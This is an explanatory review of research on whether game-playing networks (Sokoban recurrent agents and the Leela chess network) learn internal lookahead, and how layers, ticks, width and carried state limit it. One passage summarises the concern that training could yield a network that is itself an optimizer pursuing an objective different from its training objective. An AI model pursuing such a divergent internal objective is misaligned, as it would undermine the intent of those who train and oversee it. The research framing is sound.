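# Network size, depth and recurrence as conditions for learned lookahead in game-playing networks

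## What internal lookahead is, and the budgets that could limit it

A neural network performs internal lookahead when it uses information about future moves or positions to choose its current move. Researchers have looked for it mainly in networks that play chess or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A conventional chess program looks ahead because a programmer wrote a routine that tries moves, tries replies and compares the outcomes. A policy network has no such routine. It takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move after one pass through its layers, yet it can play moves whose benefit appears only several moves later.

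A game-playing network may have learned patterns that happen to pick out good long-term moves, or some of its layers may work out what happens next, which is internal lookahead. Lookahead takes computation, and a network has a limited number of channels and layers to do it with, though some designs can also rerun their layers or keep intermediate results for the next move. Experiments have begun to show which of these resources, if any, limits lookahead.

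### Lookahead, plans and search

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. It cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner without a target is stuck permanently and the level becomes unsolvable.

Suppose a Sokoban agent can push a box right or down, and pushing it right would leave it against the outer wall, which has no targets along it. The box could still slide along the wall, but no later push could move it away, so it could never reach a target. A network uses lookahead if its activations (the numbers its layers compute from the input) carry information about where the box would end up, and that information affects the current push. It has a plan if its activations represent a sequence of future actions, such as down, down, right. It searches if it also generates several candidate plans, evaluates where each one leads and chooses the best.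 *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes plans from search in roughly these terms, and allows the candidate plans to be incomplete.

A good move does not prove that a network looks ahead, because the rule "never push a box against an outer wall that has no target" handles the example correctly without any information about the future.

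*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives a position in which White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move is a blunder if you only count pieces, and it is justified only by the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. A network could choose the knight move by representing the rook move in advance, or by having learned what such sacrifices tend to look like.

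Papers in this area define planning differently. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) judges it purely by behaviour: whether an agent copes with new layouts, learns from little data and improves when given extra time to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) requires that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. By that definition, the Sokoban agent it studies does plan, using something that resembles search. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan in the same kind of agent but concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. A later paper from that group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes a process intermediate between search and its absence, in which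 path segments compete until the stronger ones suppress the weaker. In chess, Jenner's group tested a single line of play and did not settle whether the network searches, while *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines.

### The two test beds

Guez's group generated and released the standard Sokoban levels. Each is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets, and the outermost squares are always walls, leaving an 8×8 playable area. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels straight from the level generator. For the medium set (450,000 training levels), they kept only levels that a weak trained agent had failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they started with a separate medium collection and kept the 3,332 levels that a stronger agent had also failed to solve in ten attempts.

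The agents learn from reward alone, without example solutions or a model of the game. They gain 10 for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and they lose 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for each step. Guez's group gives the step penalty as 0.01. The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, which otherwise follows the same set-up closely, gives it as 0.1, so if both figures are right, the penalty for waiting is ten times as large in the second set of agents. Both use actor-critic training, in which the network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of the reward still to come, and each update makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the estimate.

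The chess work centres on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a tree search. Studies of internal lookahead remove the tree search and keep the policy network. The version that Jenner and colleagues examined is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, which keeps a separate vector of activations for each of the 64 squares. They fine-tuned it to use only the current board, without the past positions it originally received. The network learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier model had run, whereas the Sokoban agents had to learn anything like planning from reward. A comparison between the two games therefore can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training signal.

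Both test beds count a puzzle as difficult if a smaller network fails to solve it. The medium Sokoban levels are those failed by a weak agent that had one recurrent layer, ran it once per move, and kept no memory between steps. Jenner's group started from 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a smaller Leela could solve and those that the full network failed, and kept 22,500. This is a sensible way to find positions where lookahead might matter. But because the medium Sokoban levels were selected using an agent with almost no serial computation, a gap between agents on those levels probably overstates the gap on Sokoban levels in general.

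### Width, layers, ticks and carried state

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, divide the work that a network does for one move into the number of stages that must run one after another, $S$, and the work done side by side at each stage, $P$:

$$W \approx S \cdot P$$

The same total $W$ is enough for six small blocks in a row or five slightly larger ones side by side. Width (the number of channels, the size of the vectors, or the number of parallel modules) adds to $P$, and layers add to $S$.

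$S$ should matter for lookahead because the result of the third move depends on the position after the second, so working it out seems to need steps in order. Width helps the network handle several boxes or alternatives at once. The argument is not strict, because a network that extends a route from the box and from the target at the same time needs about half as many steps, and a pattern learned in training can replace a chain of steps altogether.

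The running example is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, the agent that Guez's group introduced. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer that keeps a small vector for every square of the grid and updates it from the 3×3 patch around that square. DRC($D,N$) stacks $D$ of these layers and runs the whole stack $N$ times per move. Each run is a tick. If $i_t$ is the encoded observation, $s_{t-1}$ the state left over from the previous move and $f$ one pass through the stack, then the new state is

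$$s_t = \underbrace{f(f(\dots f(s_{t-1}, i_t) \dots, i_t), i_t)}_{N \text{ times}}$$

DRC(3,3) therefore performs nine layer applications in sequence before it outputs a move, not counting the small encoder before them or the output layers after them. This count depends on a connection that carries the top layer's output back to the bottom layer at the next tick. Without it, each layer would draw only on the layer below and on its own state from the previous tick, and the longest chain would be five layer applications.

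Adding layers and adding ticks both lengthen the chain. An extra layer has its own weights, so it can compute something the other layers do not. An extra tick reuses the existing weights, which suits a repeated computation such as extending a path by one more square. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to serial computation. Among the agents of Guez and colleagues, DRC(3,3) performs nine times as many layer applications as DRC(1,1) but has only 17% more parameters (about 2.04 million versus 1.75 million). Their largest comparison network, a feedforward ResNet, has 52.6 million parameters and no recurrence.

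Temporal recurrence is the remaining budget. A DRC(3,3) agent carries its state from one move to the next, so by its fifth move up to 45 layer applications may have gone into working on the level, although each move uses only nine. Anokhin and colleagues distinguish this from ticks, which repeat the layers on one unchanged input. Carried state helps only if earlier work stays useful. An agent walking down a corridor can refine its plan on the way, but if every step posed an unrelated problem, the old state would be worthless. Carried state also doesn't help with the first move of a level, when there is nothing to carry. To get around this, experimenters sometimes give an agent thinking steps, in which it receives the same observation again and its action has no effect. Each thinking step gives DRC(3,3) another nine layer applications before its actions take effect.

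| Budget | What it adds | DRC(3,3) | 15-layer Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Parallel work | 32 channels per square | 768 numbers per square |
| Stacked layers | Serial work, new weights | 3 | 15 |
| Ticks per move | Serial work, same weights | 3 | 1 |
| Within-step depth (layers applied per move) | Total serial work for one move | 9 | 15 |
| Temporal recurrence | Serial work across moves | Yes | No |

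The depths in the table are not directly comparable because layers differ in how far they can move information. A 3×3 convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so a detailed signal needs several layer applications to cross the board, although DRC agents also have a shortcut that broadcasts a summary of the whole grid. In a transformer, a single layer can move information between any two squares.

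### What a network could compute, and what training finds

A computation is representable if some setting of the weights carries it out, and reachable if training arrives at such a setting. Extra layers or ticks can add to what is representable but not reduce it, provided that they can pass their input through unchanged. They can also make training slower or less stable, so a deeper network may end up with less lookahead than a shallower one.

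*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why training may not find a search procedure even when the network could carry one out. Gradient descent improves a network by small steps, so it needs a path of weight settings along which performance rises more or less steadily. A search procedure may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place, and half of one may perform worse than a decent rule of thumb. DRC training is also limited by how far back the training signal goes. The carried state can in principle link all 120 steps of an episode, but Guez's group sent the signal back through only 20 steps at a time.

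Because a network may be able to represent lookahead that training doesn't find, successful experiments are more informative than failed ones. If a small network learns to look ahead, then a network of that size can both represent lookahead and learn it. If it fails to, the network may have been too small, or the training too short or badly tuned, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues also raised the wider question of when training would produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. They worried that this objective might differ from the one used in training, and they conjectured that such networks would be more likely with greater model capacity and the ability to store intermediate results, as recurrent networks can. Game-playing networks allow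 a partial test of that conjecture, though a plan alone does not meet their definition of an optimizer, which requires both search and an internal objective.

### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues take the 32 activations at one square of a DRC agent and predict whether a box will later leave that square, and in which direction. The probe gives each of the five answers (up, down, left, right, never) a score $l_k = w_k^\top g$, where $g$ is the activation vector and $w_k$ is a learned direction, so it has 160 weights in all. Some of the accuracy could come from the probe computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the activations, so they compare it with a probe on the raw board. Jenner's group uses a copy of the network with random weights as its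 baseline. A probe that beats its baseline shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads out a different plan, for example by adding $w_k$ at a chosen square, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

Activation patching doesn't require a trained probe. The experimenter runs the network on a "clean" board and on a "corrupted" one that differs in a small detail, then repeats the clean run with one piece of its activations replaced by the corresponding piece from the corrupted run. If the probability of the correct move drops sharply, the replaced piece held information that the output depended on. The results depend heavily on the choice of corruption. Jenner and colleagues generated many random small changes and kept those that strongly altered the full network's preferred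 move but barely affected a weaker network's output, so that the difference would reflect whatever the stronger network does beyond simple pattern matching. Patching shows where important information is held but does not by itself reveal what that information is about, so their case for lookahead depends on the important squares being those of future moves.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

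Theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers are about what those networks can represent, so they hold for any training method. Many rest on unproved conjectures, and they typically describe inputs that grow without limit, whereas a chessboard has a fixed size.

Experiments that train many networks and vary one budget at a time test what networks can learn within that budget, and they come closest to isolating a cause. However, they usually measure reward or the share of levels solved, and both can rise without any lookahead. Comparisons of playing strength between small and large chess networks have the same weakness, and the networks compared often differ in width, depth and training all at once.

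Researchers can observe lookahead directly only by studying a network's internals. This work is laborious, so it covers few networks, and often just one training run of a given design. Researchers can also find a lookahead mechanism that does not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that in some puzzles Leela's learned preferences override its lookahead, and the network then plays a different move.

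## What a fixed number of layers can compute

A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only that many operations in sequence before it outputs a move. If each move of lookahead took one operation, the network could look ahead at most as many moves as it has layers. This limit is easiest to calculate for a convolutional network playing Sokoban, where it is much looser than it first appears.

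### Distance on a Sokoban board

Because a 3×3 convolution reaches only neighbouring squares, the activations at a square after $m$ layer applications can depend only on squares within $m$ rows and $m$ columns of it. Information about a target seven columns from a box therefore takes at least seven applications to reach the box's square.

The median solution in the unfiltered training levels takes exactly 30 steps, according to Taufeeque and colleagues. Suppose an agent had to plan all 30, and each layer application extended the plan by one step. If the carried state preserves all earlier work, a DRC($D,N$) agent has made $DNk$ layer applications by the time it chooses its $k$-th move:

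| Layer applications by | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 4 | Move 15 | Move 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | 18 | 36 | 135 | 270 |

DRC(3,3) would complete the plan while choosing its fourth move, and DRC(1,1) while choosing its thirtieth, when the level should be nearly over.

Real agents do far better than this. The memoryless DRC(1,1) agent that Guez and colleagues used to filter the medium levels solved about 95% of the easy levels.

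Part of the explanation is that 30 steps is the wrong number to compare with. The count includes the agent's walking as well as its pushes, and a network can work on the routes of four boxes in parallel. The agent also doesn't need a complete plan to choose one move, because the board shows the results of its earlier moves and it can choose again from each new position.

The network also has layers before and after the recurrent ones. In the version that Taufeeque's group trained, the encoder's two 4×4 convolutions cover a 7×7 window before the recurrent layers begin, and a fully connected layer of 256 units after them receives the activations of every square at once. The parameter counts that Guez's group reports imply that a recurrent layer has about 145,000 weights, which leaves roughly 1.6 million of DRC(1,1)'s 1.75 million elsewhere, nearly all of them in the output layers. So even the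 smallest agent ends in a fairly wide network that takes input from the whole board. The distance limit applies only to calculations inside the recurrent layers, and it matters most when distant squares have to affect each other repeatedly.

### Shortcuts across the board

DRC agents can also get around the limit inside the recurrent layers. At each tick, the network takes the mean and maximum of every channel over the whole grid, passes them through a linear layer, and copies the result to every square for the next tick. Guez's group calls this pool-and-inject. It can quickly spread a fact such as whether any box is still off its target, but 64 pooled numbers per layer can hold little information about exact routes. When they removed it from DRC(3,3), the agent learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. This result is plausible because any two squares in the 8×8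 playable area are at most seven applications apart, and DRC(3,3) makes nine applications per move.

Walls can make a route much longer than the straight-line distance, but a network can build it in fewer rounds by working from both ends. Bush and colleagues found that their agent extends several parts of its plans at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and they compare this to a parallel bidirectional search. If each application adds one step at each end, a 30-step route takes 15 applications rather than 30. DRC(3,3) completes them on its second move and DRC(1,1) on its fifteenth.

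In principle, a network could do better still by joining short segments everywhere on the board at once. One-step segments combine into segments of two steps, then four, eight, 16 and 32, so five rounds cover a 30-step route. A transformer can fully exploit this, but convolutions can't, because the ends of a long segment may lie many squares apart.

### Constant depth and logarithmic depth

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. The most relevant class here is TC0, the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however large the input, if the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input size. Each gate can check whether at least a set number of its inputs are on.

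Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, if the number of bits in each activation grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits with a fixed number of gate layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length. Roughly, a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel, so a circuit can reproduce it with a fixed number of gate layers, and the same is true of a fixed stack of transformer layers. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested, without proving it, that any equally parallel architecture would face similar limits, which would include a convolutional network run once per move.

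Complexity theorists believe that many problems requiring long chains of steps lie outside TC0. One is graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another through a given set of links. Nobody has proved that connectivity lies outside TC0, so this limit on transformers is conditional.

A little extra depth is enough to solve it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed a transformer that solves connectivity by the doubling method. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $2^\ell$ links leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

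$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

Each doubling takes two layers, and for a graph with $n$ points the whole network has $18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers. Every doubling uses the same two layers, so the construction needs no new weights as it gets deeper. Running these layers repeatedly, as Sokoban agents do with ticks, would therefore work as well as stacking them.

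To keep the number of layers low, the construction adds $n^3$ blank positions as working space, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end. Finding a path for one piece among 64 squares would take 30 layers and 262,144 extra positions. The chess transformer that Jenner's group studied has 64 positions and only 15 layers, which is fewer than the 18 layers of fixed overhead in the construction. Fifteen layers may still be enough, because most of that overhead goes on working out which position stands for which combination, and a network built for one board size could store that in its weights.

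*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) connects transformers to a model in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. All known methods for connectivity in sparse graphs appear to need a number of rounds that grows at least logarithmically, and researchers conjecture that no method can avoid this. If they are right, the depth a transformer needs for this problem probably can't grow more slowly than the logarithm either.

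In these results, any polynomial increase in width leaves a fixed-depth transformer inside TC0, so width does not substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank positions solve exactly the problems in TC0. Padded transformers that repeat a block of layers about $\log^d n$ times solve exactly those in TC$^d$, the corresponding class for circuits whose depth grows at that rate. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that this match with circuit classes holds across attention types and model widths, as long as each position has enough memory to store an index.

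### Recurrent networks that run for longer

A recurrent network can escape the fixed-depth limit, depending on how it updates its state, because each step it runs lengthens its chain of operations. If the update is linear, meaning the new state is the old one multiplied by a matrix, plus an input term, a computer can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces a thousand updates to about ten rounds. Nonlinear updates generally can't be regrouped this way.

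*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this difference. Linear recurrent networks are limited to a class of problems that circuits can solve almost as quickly as the problems fixed-depth transformers can solve. A single nonlinear recurrent layer can solve a version of graph connectivity that is probably outside that class, though the separation is again conditional. Each point in the graph has at most one outgoing link and the links arrive in order, so the network only has to remember the point it has reached and update it when the next link starts there. This resembles following a forced line of play, in which each position allows one continuation. In the paper's training experiment, only the nonlinear network stayed near-perfect on graphs larger than those it had trained on.

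The ConvLSTM layers in a DRC agent are nonlinear, so in principle they can have this advantage. At its first move, though, DRC(3,3) is as limited as a nine-layer network with no recurrence. Over the longest episode, which lasts 120 steps, it applies layers 1,080 times. Even unlimited running time does not guarantee that a particular trained network will solve a level. DRC(3,3) fails on large zig-zag levels however many thinking steps it gets.

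### Hard games on small boards

Bush and colleagues cite a 1997 proof by Culberson that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any of them. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an $n \times n$ board, without the fifty-move rule, is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board.

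These results don't help to compare architectures. No polynomial-time method plays perfect generalised chess, and none solves every Sokoban level unless PSPACE equals the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which few theorists believe. These limits apply to both shallow and deep networks, and to recurrent networks unless their running time may grow exponentially. The proofs also concern worst cases, whereas the agents play randomly generated levels and need not solve all of them.

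The Sokoban proof also relies on the number of boxes growing with the board. With four boxes, the number of arrangements grows only polynomially, and solving a level becomes a graph connectivity problem in which each arrangement is a point and each legal move a link. If we ignore interior walls, an 8×8 area allows

$$\binom{64}{4} \times 60 = 38{,}122{,}560$$

arrangements of four boxes and an agent. The doubling construction would handle this graph in 70 layers, which is deep but buildable. It would also need about $5 \times 10^{22}$ blank positions, which is not. A trained Sokoban agent must therefore rely on something much more selective than checking every arrangement, and the theorems don't tell us how many layers a selective method needs.

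The asymptotic argument does not apply to a board of fixed size, because the number of positions is finite. A network with one hidden layer can have a separate unit for each position, which switches on only when the input matches that position exactly and is connected to the correct move. With unlimited width, one hidden layer is therefore enough to play perfectly on an 8×8 board without looking ahead.

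Actual networks are far too narrow to store a table of every position. Chess has more than $10^{40}$ legal positions, while the Leela network has 109 million parameters. For the 900,000 unfiltered Sokoban levels, at about 30 positions each, the table would need about 27 million entries, while DRC(3,3) has two million parameters. Such a table would also be useless on new levels. DRC(3,3) solves 99% of unfiltered test levels, so it has not merely stored positions.

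A network can store patterns that recur across many positions, such as the rule that a box pushed into a corner stays there. In practice, networks can combine storing and computing to different degrees, and a network with few layers might compensate by storing more patterns. Consistent with this, when Guez and colleagues trained agents on only 10,000 levels, DRC(1,1) solved 33.5 percentage points fewer of the test levels than of its training levels, while the gap for DRC(3,3) was 6.5 points. DRC(1,1), which does less serial computation, seems to have learned more that applied only to the levels it had seen. This evidence is only suggestive, since DRC(3,3) also has more parameters and might generalise better for other reasons.

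### From growth rates to a particular board

Theory is strongest on how requirements grow, and there it has made a prediction that held up in training. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track the result of a sequence of permutations of five objects. They varied the number of layers from six to 24 at a width of 512, and the width from 128 to 1,024 at six layers. For each setting, they took the best of several runs and recorded the longest sequence $n$ at which it was still at least 95% accurate. With $d$ layers and width $w$, the fitted relationships were

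$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7$$

On these fits, doubling the depth from 12 to 24 layers extends the reliable length from about 55 permutations to about 310. Doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 extends it only from about 23 to 30, although it roughly quadruples the weights in each layer. Added depth therefore helps far more than added width on this task, as the theorems imply. The width fit uses only four widths, so its exact form is less certain than the contrast with depth.

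The numbers in those formulas did not come from the theorems. The theorems' constructions use four or eight layers for each doubling of length, depending on whether layers share weights, and the trained networks used 4.8. On a board of fixed size, whether a network has enough layers depends on these constants, and no known theorem gives them for Sokoban or chess. Six layers may be plenty for most 8×8 positions, or 20 may be too few.

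The theorems also do not establish that training will find the constructions. Whether it does depends on the training data, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025). The permutation networks had unusually helpful data because they received the correct running result after every permutation, which gave them a target for each intermediate step. A Sokoban agent learns from reward alone, so it has to discover which intermediate results are worth computing.

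## Stacking layers against repeating them in Sokoban agents

In theory, running the same layers several times can work as well as stacking new ones. Guez and colleagues tested this on Sokoban by training three versions of the DRC that each made nine layer applications per move but had different numbers of distinct layers. Nine distinct layers ended up about as good as three layers run three times, while one layer run nine times did worse.

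### Inside one tick

Let $c_d^n$ be the memory of layer $d$ after tick $n$ and $h_d^n$ its output, each with 32 numbers per square. The layer computes both from the output of the layer below, the encoded board $i_t$, a pooled summary $p$ of the whole grid, and its own output and memory from the previous tick:

$$(c_d^n,\, h_d^n) = \text{ConvLSTM}_{\theta_d}\left(h_{d-1}^{n},\; i_t,\; p_d^{n-1},\; h_d^{n-1},\; c_d^{n-1}\right)$$

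The weights $\theta_d$ differ between layers but not between ticks.

If $x$ stands for all the inputs except the memory, the update is

$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + u \odot \tanh(W_c * x + b_c), \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

where $*$ is a 3×3 convolution and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gates $f$, $u$ and $o$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from $x$ with further convolutions. Where $f$ is near 1 and $u$ near 0, a square keeps its old memory almost unchanged. A layer can thus hold on to a finished part of a route while it is still working on another part.

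The bottom layer has no layer below it, so a feedback connection gives it the top layer's output from the previous tick, $h_0^n = h_D^{n-1}$. Removing this connection from DRC(3,3) shortens the longest chain within a move from nine layer applications to five. When Guez's group did this, results varied more and final performance fell slightly. The small loss suggests that DRC(3,3) doesn't depend much on applying all nine in sequence, at least when it can continue the computation at the next move.

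The gates mattered more than the separate memory. A simpler layer with an output gate but no separate memory performed almost as well as the ConvLSTM while using half as many weights, but a layer without any gates trained unstably.

### Learning from reward

The agents learned with IMPALA, a system in which 200 processes play levels while a central learner updates the weights. These processes use slightly outdated weights, so a correction called V-trace reweights their experience by how likely the current network is to make the same moves.

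Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.97. The 10 points for finishing a level count for about 4 if the finish is 30 steps away. If the finish is more than 75 steps away, they count for less than the single point for putting a box on a target now. Guez and colleagues chose this fairly steep discount because it made training more stable, though it slightly lowered the best performance reached. The discount also gives agents little reason during training to avoid a greedy push that prevents a distant finish.

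Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour because they thought definitions based on mechanism could exclude too much. For example, a network might learn to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly without explicitly simulating the game, and they thought it would be odd to insist that such a network can't plan. Bush and colleagues object that mechanisms other than planning could produce planning-like behaviour. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence of which networks play well, but only indirect evidence of which ones look ahead.

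### DRC against other architectures

On unfiltered test levels, DRC(3,3) learned much faster than every alternative and also finished ahead:

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| Non-convolutional LSTM(3,3) | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
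| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

I2A, ATreeC and the value iteration network all have planning built into their design. I2A learns a model of the game and uses it to simulate 15 steps ahead, ATreeC arranges its layers as a search tree, and the value iteration network repeatedly spreads estimates of future reward across the grid. The DRC still outperformed all three on Sokoban. I2A had scored 90% in its original paper, and Guez's group attribute their lower figure partly to using a fixed set of training levels and to training I2A's model of the game from scratch alongside the agent.

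Built-in structure helped early in training on a simpler task, 32×32 mazes where the agent only had to reach a goal. After a million steps, the value iteration network solved 80% of the mazes, against 30% for DRC(3,3). By 10 million steps, DRC(3,3) was slightly ahead, with 99% against 97%.

The ResNet is the most informative comparison for depth within a move. It applies 27 convolutions in a row before each move, in nine sections of three, while DRC(3,3) has nine recurrent layer applications and a two-layer encoder. Most of the ResNet's layers also use larger, 4×4 filters, so it can move information across the board more quickly. It still performed worse than DRC(3,3), which suggests that serial computation within a move was not the main limit. However, the ResNet carries no information from one move to the next, and DRC(3,3) has also made 27 layer applications by its third move.

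This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of carried state, because the ResNet also lacks gates and repeated weights. Tuning could also have affected the result, since Guez's group tuned the training settings on DRC agents, although they tried several ResNet designs and reported the best one.

The original paper lists the ResNet at 52.6 million parameters, but the layer sizes it gives work out to roughly three million. Taufeeque and colleagues count 3.07 million in their version, along with 1.29 million for DRC(3,3) and 0.99 million for DRC(1,1). The original authors confirmed to them that some of the published counts were typing errors. With the corrected counts, the ResNet has 2.4 times as many parameters as DRC(3,3), rather than 26 times, and DRC(3,3) has 30% more than DRC(1,1), rather than 17%.

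Repeating layers and carrying state between moves were not enough for strong performance without a suitable network layout. Like DRC(3,3), the non-convolutional LSTM(3,3) has three layers, runs them three times per move and keeps its state between moves, yet it solved only 74% of levels. It first compresses the encoded board from 3,200 numbers to 200, and it carries 1,200 numbers between moves, compared with 19,200 for DRC(3,3). It also has no separate memory for each square, so it would have to learn which squares are neighbours. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the smaller state from that of lacking a memory for each square.

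### Nine layer applications, arranged three ways

The ablation compared five versions of the DRC on unfiltered levels. The parameter counts for DRC(2,2) and DRC(9,1) in the table below are estimates. They assume that each recurrent layer adds about 149,000 weights, which is the difference per layer between the two DRC networks whose weights Taufeeque and colleagues counted.

| Version | Distinct layers | Ticks | Layer applications per move | Parameters | Numbers carried per square |
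|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 million | 64 |
| DRC(2,2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | about 1.14 million | 128 |
| DRC(1,9) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.99 million | 64 |
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.29 million | 192 |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1 | 9 | about 2.18 million | 576 |

Guez and colleagues report the results as learning curves and a written description. Versions with more capacity generally did better. Among the three with nine layer applications, DRC(1,9) was less effective than DRC(3,3), while DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first but reached similar final performance.

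DRC(1,9) has the same number of parameters as DRC(1,1) but applies its layer nine times as often. It still did worse than DRC(3,3), so serial steps alone were not enough to match that network. One likely reason is that a single layer has to detect walls, extend routes and settle on the next push with the same weights at every tick. DRC(1,9) also has only a third of DRC(3,3)'s memory at each square, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these limits matters more. A version with one layer, nine ticks and 96 channels would have helped to separate them.

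This result doesn't contradict the theorems about repeated layers. The doubling construction for graph connectivity reuses the same two layers, but with an enormous amount of working space and hand-set weights, whereas DRC(1,9) had 32 channels and had to learn its weights from reward.

DRC(9,1) shows that layers can replace ticks. It runs each of its nine layers once per move, so its computation within a move uses nine different sets of weights in sequence. Its slower start is understandable, because each layer has to learn a separate function, whereas a repeated layer receives a training signal from every tick. Among the feedforward networks, the ResNet also started more slowly and was behind the plain convolutional network after 20 million steps, but it was ahead after a billion.

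Stacking layers worked better than repeating them on harder levels. Guez's group trained both networks directly on the medium set, and after a billion steps DRC(9,1) solved 94% of medium test levels, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Both networks make nine layer applications per move, so the difference can't come from the number of serial steps. More likely causes are DRC(9,1)'s additional weights and its carried state, which is three times as large. The 2.5-point gap is modest, but it counts against the idea that repetition is what makes these agents good at planning.

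Guez's group also tested the DRC(9,1) agent on the hard levels, where it solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of evaluation. A conventional tree search guided by the move probabilities of a smaller network, DRC(1,1), solved 94% but took ten hours. These levels don't allow a fair comparison of DRC(9,1) with DRC(3,3), because the group chose levels that a DRC(3,3) agent had failed.

Bush and colleagues cite the 2019 paper as showing that ticks improve performance and generalisation, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Most of the paper's size comparisons set DRC(3,3) against DRC(1,1), which changes the number of layers and the number of ticks together. The ablation doesn't include a DRC(3,1) agent, which would have isolated the effect of ticks. Only DRC(1,9) and DRC(1,1) differ in ticks alone, and the paper's text doesn't compare them directly. Extra ticks may well help a network with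 few layers, because they add serial computation without adding parameters, but the nine-layer DRC(9,1) managed with one tick per step.

All five versions in the ablation carried their state from one move to the next, so even DRC(1,1) could build up a long chain of operations over an episode. The differences between versions therefore show what layers and ticks add when temporal recurrence is already there. Guez's group used the memoryless DRC(1,1) to filter the medium levels for the dataset but didn't include it in the ablation. Anokhin and colleagues later removed carried state while holding computation per move roughly equal.

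### Fewer levels and more boxes

To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 distinct levels. In every case, DRC(3,3) solved more unseen levels and had a smaller gap in performance between training and test levels. This is contrary to the usual expectation that a larger network overfits more when data is scarce.

Training on only 1,000 levels also hurt performance on those same 1,000 levels. Guez's group suggest that a large collection includes some easy levels, which let an agent make early progress before moving on to harder ones. An agent that never solves a difficult level gets no reward for finishing it, so it has little to memorise.

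DRC(3,3) may have done better only because it explored more successfully. Training both networks to imitate an expert's moves tests this, because imitation removes the need to explore. The two networks had similar training errors on small datasets, but DRC(3,3) was again more accurate on unseen levels, so its advantage doesn't come only from better exploration. DRC(3,3) may still have simply stored a better set of patterns, rather than computing more of each answer when choosing a move.

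The extrapolation test gave agents trained on four-box levels up to seven boxes on a grid of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and still solved more than 90% of levels. DRC(1,1) lost 18.5% and solved fewer than 80%. I2A lost 34% in the same set-up, according to its original paper.

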